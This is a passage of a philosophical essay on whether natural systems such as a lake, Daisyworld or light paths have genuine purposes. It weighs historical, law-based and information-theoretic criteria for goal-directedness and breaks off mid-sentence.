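The warden keeps the sluice at that height because she thinks it is good for the birds, so her behaviour easily meets this requirement. Natural selection is a harder case. In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen repeats Bedau's example of crystals that undergo natural selection in a world with no life. Some kinds become common because of what they do, but nothing is good for a crystal. If the example works, natural selection is not sufficient for purpose.

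We can say that piling up sticks became common among beavers because it kept them safe, and that safety is good for them. But selection depends on how many offspring beavers leave, so a habit that made them ill but doubled their litters might have spread just as well. The benefit therefore helps explain a habit only where it also helps the beaver reproduce, as protection from wolves does.

One might also doubt that nature contains any value that could explain behaviour. William James, quoted in Bauer's *Normativity without Artifice* (2007), says that we talk as though survival were a goal existing in the physical world, when it is only a hypothesis in the mind of an onlooker. Bedau replies that the value in question is not moral value. We can find out whether a plant is healthier with water by studying plants.

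### Correction and its imitations

Bauer is not satisfied with this sort of answer. To say what a thing is for is to say what it ought to do, whether or not it does it. A student raises a hand to get the teacher's attention even if the teacher never looks up. So anyone who thinks that natural things literally have purposes must find standards in nature. The bare history of selection doesn't obviously contain any. Some lineages died out and others didn't, but it isn't clear why we should say that the survivors met a standard. Even if there were one, it would apparently make no difference, since the same lineages would have died out without it. Human standards do make a difference, because people change what they do when they see they have fallen short.

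Bauer therefore places a "sensitivity condition" on literal talk of purposes, which requires that what happens somehow respond to whether the standard has been met. He argues that his opponents already accept this condition implicitly. He quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske's complaint about botanists who say that a plant changes colour in order to attract pollinators. Dretske says the plant would change colour whether or not any pollinators came.

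Self-correction is a sign that a system has a standard, but Bauer warns of three imitations: there may be no targeted correction, or the correction may be random or merely historical. The lakes can illustrate all three. After a storm, the water behind the natural sill falls again, but its new level depends on the inflow, regardless of the nests. If the sill wears down and a rockfall happens to raise it to its old height, the correction is real but random, and the next rockfall could flood the nests. The correction is merely historical if a warden spent years adjusting a sluice to the right height but has since left, and nobody will adjust it if the birds' needs change.

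Bauer's approach and a simple reading of Wright's treat the abandoned sluice differently. The sluice is there because it kept nests dry, so on Wright's formula it seems to still have that purpose. Biologists face a similar problem with organs that are no longer used. Garson mentions a blind cave fish with the remains of eyes. Eyes helped its distant ancestors survive, but nobody thinks the remains are for seeing. A common remedy is to count only recent selection. Bauer holds that evolution, individual learning and social practices can all supply genuine standards.

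### Gaia

A real dispute about the whole Earth has the same form. In 1974 the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed that living things keep the atmosphere fit for life, an idea known as the Gaia hypothesis. They described this as regulation "by and for the biosphere". The word "by" makes a claim about mechanisms, such as bacteria releasing gases, while "for" adds a claim about purpose, which needs different evidence.

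The biologist W. Ford Doolittle objected in "Is Nature Really Motherly?" (1981) that he could see no way for natural selection to produce such an arrangement. Selection favours traits that help an organism's own descendants. A microbe that used energy to improve the air for everyone would leave fewer descendants than neighbours that breathed the same air without contributing. Richard Dawkins added in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that selection among planets would require a population of competing planets, most of which had failed.

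The Earth's long habitability doesn't answer this. Nobody could have evolved on a planet that lost its air early on, so any observers will find that their planet has long been habitable. They are like a visitor whose guide shows her only the thousand lakes that survived all ten dangers.

Andrew Watson and Lovelock responded in 1983 with a mathematical model called Daisyworld, an imaginary planet with black and white daisies under a sun that slowly brightens. White daisies reflect 75 per cent of the sunlight, bare ground 50 per cent and black daisies 25 per cent. Both kinds have the same growth rate,

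β = 1 − 0.003265·(22.5 − T)²,

where T is the temperature of their own patch in degrees Celsius. They grow fastest at 22.5 °C and not at all below about 5 °C or above about 40 °C. The model multiplies this rate by the fraction of ground that is still bare, and a fixed 30 per cent of the daisies die in each unit of time.

For both kinds of daisy to hold steady, they must grow at the same rate. Black patches are about 10 degrees warmer than white ones, so the black daisies must be at about 27.5 °C and the white at about 17.5 °C, equally far from the best temperature. At these temperatures the growth rate β is about 0.92, and growth balances death when daisies cover 67 per cent of the ground. These values stay the same as the sun brightens, and only the proportions of black and white daisies change.

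Black and white daisies both survive while the sun's brightness rises from about 0.74 to 1.36 times its standard value. Without daisies, the planet's average temperature would rise from about 5 °C to about 51 °C over this range, but with them it falls from about 26 °C to about 19 °C, because white daisies gradually replace black ones. No daisy detects the planet's temperature, and there are no rival planets. Watson and Lovelock showed that regulation of this kind needs neither foresight nor selection among planets.

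Daisyworld also does better than the lake when we change what its inhabitants need. The lake went on spilling as before when its wildlife changed. But if we shift the daisies' growth curve upwards by 7.5 degrees and leave the sun at its standard brightness, the planet's average temperature rises from about 22 °C to between 30 and 31 °C. What is good for the daisies therefore helps to explain the temperature.

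Black daisies spread under a dim sun because their own patches are warmer than those of the white daisies. They also warm the planet, but this helps the white daisies too and gives the black ones no advantage over them. Suppose black daisies also gave off a vapour that formed bright clouds and cooled the whole planet. They would still spread under a dim sun, because their patches would still be the warmest, and the planet would freeze sooner. The model regulates the climate because Watson and Lovelock made the colour that warms a daisy also warm the planet. It doesn't show that anything happens for the sake of the planet or of life in general, and it was never meant as evidence that the real Earth works this way.

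Doolittle later became more sympathetic to Gaia. In a 2014 paper on natural selection "through survival alone", he considered whether things that don't reproduce might still undergo a kind of selection, since the stable ones last and the others disappear. If so, lakes might too, since those with soft outlets drain away and the old lakes that remain tend to have hard ones. But this selection would at most favour hard outlets for preserving the lake, which would have lasted just as long with no frogs in it.

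### Copies without a history

If purpose depends on history, an exact copy of an animal might have none. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a tree in a swamp and, by chance, producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of him, now known as Swampman. Its heart would pump blood, but no earlier heart would explain why it was there. Capraru accepts that Swampman's organs have no functions, and thinks this is less absurd than it sounds.

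Philosophers who appeal to natural selection often dismiss thought experiments in which lightning strikes a swamp and creates a living thing, so Nguyen offers a case that he expects to happen. Biologists are trying to build a simple living cell from lifeless molecules. Such a cell would need a part that takes in food and uses it for growth and repair. This part would apparently have a function, although the cell had no ancestors. In reply to the suggestion that the function comes from the biologists' intentions, Nguyen imagines an expert who, after hitting her head, builds a perfect copy of the first cell while believing that the feeding part is for storing information. The part still seems to be for feeding the cell, though neither selection nor her intentions gave it that function.

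Someone who thinks function depends on history can agree that the part feeds the cell and that the cell would die without it. Those facts describe what the part contributes, but they don't explain why it is there. People use "function" for both, so the disagreement about the cell is partly about the word. This gives little support to the claim that the lake has a purpose. Unlike the lake, a cell is alive and may have interests of its own, so a part can be good for it.

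Learning makes the objection less serious for goals. Suppose an accident produces a copy of a dog. On its first morning, it may go to a certain cupboard only because its brain happens to be wired that way. If it finds food there and goes back the next day because of that, its behaviour now satisfies Wright's formula, even though the dog has no ancestors. Bennett calls the idea of an animal that could learn but had not evolved "biologically lunatic", but he sees no confusion in it. A copy of the lake with the glacier could last a thousand years without once repeating something because it had worked before.

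### Goals before Darwin

William Harvey wrote in 1628 that the function of the heart was to keep the blood moving in a circle. He knew nothing about natural selection, so he can hardly have meant that selection had favoured hearts for doing this. Garson reports two replies to this objection. Karen Neander held that the theory is about what modern biologists mean by "function". Ruth Millikan held that it is about what functions are, and that people could recognise functions before they knew this, just as they could recognise water long before they knew it was H₂O.

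Capraru has a simpler answer. Aristotle and the theologian William Paley would have disagreed with us about how stomachs came to exist, but they would have agreed that digestion has something to do with why stomachs exist. On this view, people before Darwin understood the "because" in Wright's formula but were wrong or ignorant about what made it true.

Dennett's position is harder to defend in this way, because he thought we need evolution to work out what an animal wants. Bennett's fly-catcher, which occasionally gets a mouthful of bark, might be trying to get flies and sometimes making a mistake, or trying to get small dark things and succeeding every time. Dennett would ask which result natural selection had favoured. Bennett thinks we can usually find out by watching the animal for longer. If it has other ways of catching flies and ignores every other chance to eat bark, it wants flies,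 and the bark was a mistake.

Bennett can say this and still give evolution a place in his theory. We find out which goal fits an animal's behaviour by watching it. Evolution or learning explains why the fit is not an accident, and so why we can rely on it next time. People could have good reason to rely on it without knowing about evolution. For example, a farmer whose dog had learned to open the larder could see why it kept going back.

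## The view that real purpose in nature would need laws of its own

When a dog returns to a larder where it once found food, its nerves and muscles produce all of its movements. On one account, the dog has a purpose because of what it has learned, even though ordinary physics determines how it moves. A stricter view holds that a purpose in nature is genuine only if the end itself determines what happens and no underlying mechanistic law would determine the same outcome.

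Hardly anyone now believes in purposes of this kind. But Kodaj argues that people who say science has ruled them out should have a reasonably clear idea of what they would be. One of the attempts he examines is "What Would Teleological Causation Be?" (2006), in which the philosophers John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan use Aristotle's falling rock as their example.

### A rock that seeks the centre of the Earth

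A teleological law has to do more than name an end. We can't predict from "Rocks seek the centre of the Earth" alone whether a rock will drop straight down or spiral. We also need to know the obstacles in the rock's way and have a rule that picks one path from those still open.

The simplest rule is that the rock takes the fastest path to the centre. This rule fails if a bucket hangs below the rock, because the fastest path then goes round the bucket, whereas a real rock lands in it. Hawthorne and Nolan therefore compare paths only over the next short period. At every moment, the rock takes the path that will, for some time afterwards, give it a greater speed towards the centre than any alternative. Moving straight down at first gives it more speed towards the centre than moving sideways, so it falls into the bucket and stays there.

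William James thought that the ability to find a way around obstacles set minds apart. Iron filings press against a card that separates them from a magnet, he wrote in 1890, but Romeo soon finds another way to Juliet if a wall stands between them. By this standard, lake water is like the filings. The valley below is lower than the lake bed, but water that has sunk to the height of the sill doesn't rise even a centimetre to get there, which is why the lake remains.

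Kodaj objects that the rule can pick out the wrong end. He imagines a Moon Stone that jumps 99.9 per cent of the remaining distance to the Moon every five seconds, and covers the whole distance once it is within a kilometre. Starting from the Earth, it arrives in three jumps. Between jumps it falls as Hawthorne and Nolan's rock does, so by their criterion it is heading for the centre of the Earth. He also doubts that the rule extends to ends other than places. A king who means to conquer Prussia may do better by waiting, and a foetus doesn't develop as fast as its chemistry would allow.

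### Minds, value and the future

Hawthorne and Nolan's rock "chooses" a path only in the sense that it is disposed to move that way, so their law doesn't require a mind. Earlier philosophers disagreed about whether natural ends require one. According to McDonough's *Introduction* (2020), the opening chapter of a history of teleology, Aristotle located ends in the natures of things, without an intelligent designer. Later medieval philosophers followed Aristotle in much else but tended to side with Plato in tracing natural ends to a mind outside the things themselves.

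The law doesn't involve value either, and would still hold if the centre of the Earth were bad for rocks. Kodaj thinks goals in general needn't involve value, since a man can set out to count the blades of grass in his garden for no reason at all. McDonough describes a similar reading of the philosopher Avicenna, on which he accepted that everything aims at what is or seems good, but denied that being or seeming good is what makes something an end.

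The most common worry is that an end would have to cause the earlier steps that lead to it. Hawthorne and Nolan reply, according to Kodaj, that events that never happen can't cause anything, so if ends worked by backward causation, every process with an end would be bound to reach it. The rock in the bucket never reaches the centre, but the law still explains why it fell. Tugby makes the same point about a knife, which can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything.

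### A lake with a law of its own

Suppose the lake's purpose were genuine in this strict sense. Its outflow could take any value from 0 to 3 m³/s, and a basic law of nature would always set it to the value that brought the water most quickly to the middle of the range the lake's animals need. For the present animals, that midpoint is 0.75 m.

In the drought, with an inflow of 0.4 m³/s, this imaginary lake would release no water, even though its surface stood 0.35 m above an open sill. The level would rise by 3.5 cm a day until it reached 0.75 m on the twelfth day.

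A hydrologist could still describe this lake with a short rule. The outflow is zero below 0.75 m and 3 m³/s above it, and at exactly 0.75 m the lake lets out as much as it receives. The rule mentions no animals and is hardly longer than k·h.

Under any deterministic teleological law, the end and the circumstances together settle what a system does. Each set of circumstances then has one outcome, so we can list the outcomes in a table that leaves out the end. The existence of such an input-output rule therefore can't by itself make a purpose fake, since otherwise purposes would be impossible even in a world whose laws made water stand still for the sake of frogs.

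The rule's shortness cannot be the whole reason either, since the imaginary lake also has a short rule. But that rule works only while the same animals live there. If birds that need between 1.5 and 2 m of water replaced them, the water would rise to 1.75 m and the hydrologist would have to add a clause. Each new species would need another clause, and the clauses would have nothing in common except that each gave the middle of the range that some animal needed. The ordinary lake's rule stays the same whatever lives in the water. A short rule counts against a purpose when it still works after the supposed goal has changed, because that shows the goal was making no difference.

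Bennett can accept this if his unity condition also applies to what a system would do in other circumstances. The imaginary lake then meets the condition, because no single mechanistic rule covers what it would do for every kind of animal.

### Taylor on which law is basic

Charles Taylor, whose work Bennett built on, made the order of the laws his main concern in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). Under a teleological law, in his sense, an event happens because the situation is one in which that event is required for a certain end. Taylor pointed out that this condition can be observed, so such explanations need not appeal to hidden forces, as they are reputed to do. Before seeing whether the outflow stops, we can work out that the shallows will stay wet only if it does.

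Taylor also thinks it matters whether a more basic law explains the teleological one. If a non-teleological law explains why the required events happen, the tendency towards the end is a by-product, as in a thermostat. If the teleological law is basic, the tendency has no further explanation, and only departures from it need one. Newton's first law treats motion similarly, since a body needs a cause to turn but not to keep moving steadily in a straight line.

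The physiologist Denis Noble objected in 1967 that any situation that requires an event for some end can also be described without mentioning the end, so a non-teleological correlation is always available. Taylor answered, in effect, that such correlations do not amount to a more basic law if all they have in common is that the event was required for the end. Like the hydrologist's list of species, they would not help us predict the next case.

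The ordinary lake fails Taylor's test no matter how complicated its rule is. If the outlet were so irregular that the outflow followed an equation forty lines long, Bennett might move the lake up his scale. But physics would still explain the equation, so Taylor would consider the purpose no more real than before.

Rabbits and people also fail this test if physics accounts for everything in their nerves. Anyone who adopts the test must either hope that physiology will turn out to be incomplete or accept that no living thing has a real purpose, which would make the lake's lack of one less interesting.

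In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), Thomas Nagel (a different philosopher from Ernest Nagel) suggests that if the laws of physics are not fully deterministic, they might leave room for teleological laws that make steps towards outcomes such as life more probable. Such laws could be hard to detect. Suppose that physics gives each rockfall an even chance of helping the lake's animals, and a teleological law raises the chance to 60 per cent. About sixty in a hundred rockfalls would then help, but even without the law, at least sixty would help in about one in thirty-five sets of a hundred.

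Kodaj's own definition concerns dispositions and doesn't mention laws. A thing has a goal in the strict sense if it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach it, and that disposition doesn't reduce to the properties of the thing's parts or of anything else. He thinks a marble in a bowl doesn't meet even the first condition, because barriers inside the bowl would stop it, whereas a hungry rat would find a way round them. The lake certainly fails the second, since the weight of the water and the shape of the rock account for the spill.

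He leaves open whether whole ecosystems have properties that don't reduce to those of their parts. If they do, the frogs, reeds and herons might together have a goal in his sense. The spill would not be evidence of that goal, though, because the spill would continue in the same way without them.

### Ordinary laws as causes

An account of purpose can also give laws a role without adding new ones to physics. Koons's *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation* starts from cases in which a causal connection between two things itself helps cause something. For example, piling up sticks deepens a beaver's pond, and this connection helps explain why beavers pile up sticks.

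Millikan had objected that only past cases can explain why something is there, since it is unclear how a truth about what it does now could cause it to be there now. Koons replies that a causal law holds at all times and so isn't a fact about the present, and he thinks such timeless facts can enter into causal explanations of present things. He also complains that if function depends on past success, a newly invented device that does what its designer intended has no function until its success leads to copies.

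On his definition, a feature has a certain effect as its function if three conditions hold:

1. Things of that kind have the feature partly because a causal law links the feature to the effect.
2. The effect belongs to a system of such effects that mostly support one another.
3. Things of that kind exist partly because of this mutual support.

The first condition is Wright's, which by itself also fits things like the limestone rims at Plitvice. Koons borrows another example from Alvin Plantinga, in which a murderous regime spreads a gene through a persecuted minority because the gene damages their sight. The gene is there because of the damage, but it would be odd to call the damage its function. The second condition excludes this case because poor sight doesn't support the rest of what the body does.

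The lake's outlet resembles another of his examples, a channel that stays open because fast water keeps it clear of silt. The current's effect of keeping the outlet open might meet the first condition. But this effect is not part of a system of mutually supporting effects, and no such system explains why there are lakes. Dry nests fail even the first condition, since they play no part in why the sill is there.

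One might doubt that a law can be a cause at all. Particular ponds protected particular beavers, and listing the law as a further cause seems to count the same thing twice. Koons can reply that if sticks had not tended to deepen ponds, the habit would not have spread. So the connection matters to the explanation, whether or not we call it a cause.

In a later paper that Kodaj quotes, Koons goes much further and says that all causal powers are inherently teleological. That would make water's power to run downhill teleological too. Kodaj objects that an electron repels other electrons, but not for the sake of repelling them, and that there are no better or worse ways for it to repel them.

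### Light between a fish and a heron

Physics itself contains a principle, Pierre de Fermat's, that seems to explain a path by where it ends. *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics* (2009) counts explanations as candidates for teleology when they appeal to a likely or expected outcome, as when we say that a missile swerved in order to hit its target. Fermat's principle, according to which light travels between two points by the quickest path, looks like another candidate. Fermat used it in 1662 to explain why light bends as it enters water. Physicists now say that the travel time is stationary, meaning that a very small change in the path makes almost no difference to the time.

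Suppose that light travels from a fish to a heron's eye. The eye is at height a above the water, the fish is at depth b, and the horizontal distance between them is d. Light moves at speed v₁ in air and v₂ in water. If it crosses the surface at a horizontal distance x from the heron, the journey takes

T(x) = √(a² + x²)/v₁ + √(b² + (d − x)²)/v₂.

The time is stationary where the derivative of T is zero:

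x/(v₁·√(a² + x²)) = (d − x)/(v₂·√(b² + (d − x)²)).

Dividing x by the length of the path in air gives the sine of θ₁, the angle between that path and the vertical. The other side contains the sine of θ₂, the corresponding angle in water. So

sin θ₁/v₁ = sin θ₂/v₂,

which is Snell's law.

If the eye is 60 cm above the water, the fish 80 cm below it and the horizontal distance between them 1.4 m, light crosses the surface 80 cm horizontally from the heron's eye. The sines of the light's angles from the vertical are 0.8 in air and 0.6 in water, the same 4 to 3 ratio as the speeds of light in air and water. This path is 2 m long and takes 7.78 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The straight line is 2 cm shorter but takes 7.86 nanoseconds, because more of it is in the water.

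Claude Clerselier, a follower of Descartes, objected to Fermat that nature acts without foreknowledge and so can't pick the quickest path. Leibniz defended explanations by purpose, like Fermat's. He held that everything in nature can be explained completely by efficient causes (what pushes what), and also completely by final causes, which reflect God's wisdom in choosing the laws. He thought Snell would have taken far longer to find his law of refraction if he had first tried to work out how light is formed. Leibniz therefore rejected the assumption behind the strict view, because he held that a complete mechanical account of light didn't make its purpose any less real.

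The usual modern reply begins by comparing the inputs each law requires. Snell's law uses the direction of the light as it meets the surface to give its direction on the other side, and requires no destination. To use Fermat's principle, we have to supply one. Light leaves the fish in all directions, and we ask about the part that reaches the heron because that is the part we are interested in. If a lily pad blocks the path, that light hits the pad and doesn't go round it.

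The principle holds because light travels as waves. Light that takes neighbouring routes adds up if it arrives in step and cancels out if it doesn't. Moving the crossing point a tenth of a millimetre from where Snell's law puts it changes the travel time by about 1 per cent of one oscillation of green light. Moving it the same distance from where the straight line crosses changes the time by more than 40 oscillations. Light that takes the straight line and neighbouring routes therefore cancels out, and we see the fish along the path given by Snell's law.

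Light doesn't always take the quickest path. In a round room 10 m across with a mirrored wall, a lamp and an eye are at the same height, each 3 m from the centre on opposite sides. Some light reaches the eye by reflecting off the wall at a point halfway between them, a path of 11.66 m. Reflecting off any nearby point at that height would make the path shorter. Leibniz knew of such cases and said that nature takes the most determinate path, which can be the longest. That saves the principle, but it is harder to see the wisdom in taking the longest path.

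Mechanics has a similar principle, called the principle of least action. The action is a quantity calculated from a system's energies over its whole motion, and under this principle the actual motion makes the action stationary. Pierre Maupertuis, an early champion of the principle, used it to try to give purpose a place in mathematical physics. Veldman (2023) argues in *Mathematizing Metaphysics* that the metaphysics built on it failed because nobody could model it coherently in mathematics, not because of experiments or philosophical objections.

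In *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics*, Glick discusses Ben-Menahem's argument that the principle of least action no longer suggests final causes, because quantum theory yields it as a limiting case. Glick doesn't think that deriving the principle from something deeper removes its implications. He treats it as a constraint on how a system can develop over time, and such a constraint can explain what happens without causing it. This idea comes from Marc Lange, who gives the example of a mother who can't divide 23 strawberries equally among three children. The fact that 23 isn't divisible by three explains her failure, even though nothing is aiming at that outcome.

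This bears on Taylor's test because, as Glick (2023) notes, the principle is in many contexts equivalent to the ordinary laws of motion. When two laws each follow from the other, the mathematics doesn't show which is basic. Someone could insist that the law about whole paths is the basic one. Even then, the end of a path would not be a goal in the way that the centre of the Earth was for the rock, because we can count wherever the object arrives as the end of its path.

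It is also easy to write a rule as a statement about what is best. For example, the lake's outflow is the one that minimises (outflow − k·h)². The smallest possible value is zero, so this only restates the spill rule. Fermat's principle is more interesting because travel time has a meaning independent of the law. For a comparable principle to hold for the lake, the spill would have to maximise something like the number of surviving animals, and the drought has already shown that it does not.

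## What counts as one simple mechanism

We can describe the same spill with a rule about water or, with a little ingenuity, a rule about what is best, so the wording alone can't show whether the purpose is real. The undercutting argument also needs the mechanistic rule to be short and single. Few people would deny that k·h is both, but a critic who can choose what "single" means can reach any conclusion. For example, the lake has about 150 mechanisms if each centimetre of water needs its own rule, and even a rabbit has only one if a rule can be any length.

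### Joining rules with "or"

Suppose an animal digs when it smells worms, climbs when it sees fruit, and waits by a hole when it hears scratching. It seems to have three mechanisms, though we could join them with "or" into a single rule. We can do this with any finite list of inputs and outputs, so if every rule stated in one sentence counted as one simple mechanism, no animal would have a goal.

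We can't ensure that a description covers only one mechanism by banning the word "or", because we can hide the "or" inside a new word. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. "Bleen" reverses the colours. Someone who grew up with these words would need an "or" and a date to define "green".

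Bennett discusses an animal's warning call, to which its companions respond by running, searching, freezing, climbing or digging, depending on their situation. We could say that the caller wants them to run in one situation, search in another, and so on. Bennett thinks it is more credible that the caller wants them to do whatever is appropriate when a predator is nearby. He therefore treats the long list as something that still needs unifying.

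Bennett doesn't say exactly when a list becomes unified, but another of his examples suggests a test. Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. They happen to be exactly the cities he knows that have a ward system. "Joe hates cities with wards" is a single sentence, but as Bennett points out, it gives us no reason to expect Joe to hate the next such city he comes across.

We could therefore count a rule as single if seeing it hold in some cases gives us reason to expect it to hold in the others. For example, we can roughly predict the outflow at 0.7 m from measurements at 0.5 m and 0.9 m, but knowing that the animal digs for worms doesn't help us predict what it does when it hears scratching. The test isn't perfectly sharp, because what we have reason to expect depends on what else we know, but a rule can't pass just because we coined a word that covers all its cases.

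### Why physics is not the rival

The basic laws of physics pass that test easily, because they cover the digging, the climbing and the waiting, and we expect them to hold in the next case too. But if we count them as one mechanistic generalisation, we have to conclude that nothing has a goal.

Bennett answers that an explanation competes with one that cites a goal only if it covers "just this range of data". Physics covers the animal's hunting, but also its sneezing and its falls from branches, so it doesn't compete. He doubts that physiology will find anything common to all the food-seeking that isn't also found in other kinds of behaviour.

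Taken strictly, this answer would also mean that the lake's apparent purpose is real, because the spill rule covers even the dry days when the spill harms the animals.

We should require that we can easily narrow the rival explanation to the cases the goal covers, without referring to the goal. If we add one number to the spill rule, requiring the water to stand above 1 m, the rule covers roughly the occasions on which a strong spill protects the nests. To narrow physics to the hunting, we would have to specify which arrangements of the animal's particles count as hunting, and nobody knows how to do that without either listing them or mentioning food.

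To predict what the animal will do from the laws of motion, we would also need the position and speed of everything in it, which is far more information than the one gauge reading the spill rule requires.

### How many parameters

Bennett allows a single kind to vary in "some small number of parameters", arguing that one mechanism with adjustable settings could handle all the cases. He doesn't say how small the number must be.

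Limiting the number of parameters would not ensure that a mechanism is simple, because one parameter can hold any amount of information. Suppose we number an animal's ten possible movements from 0 to 9 and list the digits for what it does in a thousand situations. Putting a decimal point in front of the list turns it into a single number between 0 and 1. The rule "in situation n, make the movement that matches the nth digit after the decimal point" covers all thousand situations with that one parameter.

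The trick only moves the complexity into the digits. A thousand digits take about 3,322 bits to write down, as many as the original list, and each digit affects only one reaction. But the lake's k needs only two or three digits, and changing any of them changes the outflow at every height. So we should measure parameters in bits instead of counting them.

This also removes the puzzle of whether the lake whose rock has a second, higher notch follows two rules or one rule with a kink. Either way, the notch adds about two numbers to the description of the lake's behaviour.

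### One kind of input to the lake

A hydrologist distinguishes rain, snowmelt and the flood from a burst beaver dam, but at the sill they all act only through the height of the water, so they count as one kind of input to the lake. Animals, too, can respond to something other than what we first thought, like the one that seemed to detect fear but was detecting a smell. We can test such cases, for instance by releasing the smell when no frightened animal is nearby.

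However, if we look far enough inside an animal, we may always find something that its inputs have in common. Suppose that a rustle, a paw print and a glimpse of orange fur all excite the same cluster of nerve cells, which makes the animal flee. Someone who doesn't believe that animals have goals could then say that a single mechanism links one kind of input, the firing of these cells, to fleeing.

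The best answer is to draw the boundary at the sense organs, where the rustle and the paw print still have nothing in common. The cluster is then part of how the animal registers the tiger. Bennett suggests that thinking and wanting may require something like this cluster. Links between input and output that serve the same goal would then be more likely to share part of their physical route through the animal. He also says that two mechanisms can share most of their matter, so we couldn't count mechanisms by counting parts of the brain.

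A lake has no sense organs, so its boundary is less clear. We could treat the upstream inflow as its input instead of the water height at the sill. The rule would then be a weighted average of past inflow. That rule is still short, so the choice makes little difference here.

### Agents and devices

We can avoid counting mechanisms by asking which kind of description predicts the behaviour better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this question into a calculation. It describes a device by its outputs for given inputs, and an agent by what the agent is trying to achieve.

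Before seeing any behaviour, they give "device" and "agent" an equal probability of one half. Let x be the inputs and y the outputs. M_d(y|x) is the probability of those outputs if the system is a device, averaged over all the devices under consideration, and M_g(y|x) is the same for agents. Since the two halves cancel, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y|x) / (M_g(y|x) + M_d(y|x)).

In the most general version, a device whose description takes ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ) in the average. Each extra bit halves that weight, so simple rules start with more weight than complex ones.

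Orseau and colleagues tested a simpler version with a triangle that moves around a grid of walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion fixed devices, which always make the same move in a given situation. The calculation also averages over devices that are less consistent. If the triangle makes the same move on all six visits to a situation, the average probability of those moves is 1 in 84, compared with 1 in 4,096 under random guessing. An agent knows the map and takes a quickest route to one of the balloons, apart from some proportion of mistakes.

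The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability. Lower values are better, and each extra point means the behaviour is about 2.7 times less probable.

| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
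| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The wall-following triangle is the most like the lake, because one might say that it wants to avoid walls until one notices the rule. Its result strongly favoured a device, whether the margin is 17.24, as the paper states, or 25.46, the difference between the paper's own figures. But avoiding walls was not among the four goals tested, so the result shows only that this triangle was not looking for a balloon. The goal of avoiding walls would probably have done badly too, since in open space almost any move achieves it.

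When the triangle changed its target, the result depended on which agents the test included. With agents that never change their minds, the agent score was 92.14, and the device won.

For random movement, the method gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. Treating each move as a one-in-four guess would score 138.63, better than either of the two descriptions the method compares. The device description gets a high probability only because the method doesn't include this third option. The method might also classify a landslide as a device, even though no short rule describes it, so a high probability of being a device does not establish the second premise of the argument against the lake.

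Orseau and colleagues agree with Bennett that a system with a mechanism can also have a goal. Their example is a network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo that only reacts to the position on the board. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. They disagree with Bennett about the thermostat, whose rule and goal are about equally simple. They place it "on the knife edge", while Bennett calls the goal false. We could get his answer by assuming from the start that a system is more likely to be a device, but the thermostat's behaviour would give us no reason to.

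### Measures without a mechanical rival

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random behaviour instead of with a device. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction from the goal of getting cheese beats a random guess by

0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. In a larger grid, an agent that moved as well as possible scored 37.8 when its target was a single square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when the target was two, three and four squares long. The scores don't fall at every step, but MacDermott and colleagues reasonably conclude that succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. Keeping the lake's animals alive is easy in this sense, since any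 steady inflow within a fourfold range is enough.

The lake would probably still score above zero, because the sill keeps bringing the level back, whereas random outflow would let it drift. But we could not tell from the score that k·h predicts the outflow far better than the goal does. The score also depends on which goals we allow. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anything with a fixed response to each situation is maximally goal-directed if its own actions can count as the goal. The lake would then get the maximum score for releasing k·h. To avoid this, they measure goals in terms of results, and mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative.

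*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a score that allows for limited ability. A score of 1 means a system does as well as its abilities permit, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The lake cannot be scored this way because its sill can respond to a given water level in only one way, which makes its best possible performance the same as its random performance.

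*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a test of whether a system's physical behaviour is consistent with reading it as a rational agent with beliefs and a goal. (A POMDP is a problem in which one has to act without seeing everything relevant.) The test doesn't compare predictions. A system could pass it even if a short rule also covered everything the system did, so passing would not answer the argument against the lake.

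A goal can also explain most of what a system does, but not all of it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B try to reach a square in a maze. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. So the shortest accurate description of the model has to mention keys as well as the goal. Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the model's position and target from its internal activity, and they argue that behaviour alone cannot show how a system pursues a goal.

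Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such method measures goal-directedness objectively. They think the scores show only how well a formal model fits a system. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and such goals are hard to separate in general without defining them very precisely. The lake's supposed goal is equally vague, since it might be to preserve all the wildlife, only the frogs, or only the nests. But we can see that the rule predicts better than any of these goals without choosing between them, because on most days each goal is consistent with many outflows and the rule gives just one.

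### The lake in bits

There is a standard way of weighing a description's simplicity against its accuracy, called minimum description length. As *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) explains, we choose the description with the smallest total of two lengths:

total length = length of the description + length of the data, given the description.

The second length is what we still have to write down once we have the description. To apply this to the lake, let us assume that:

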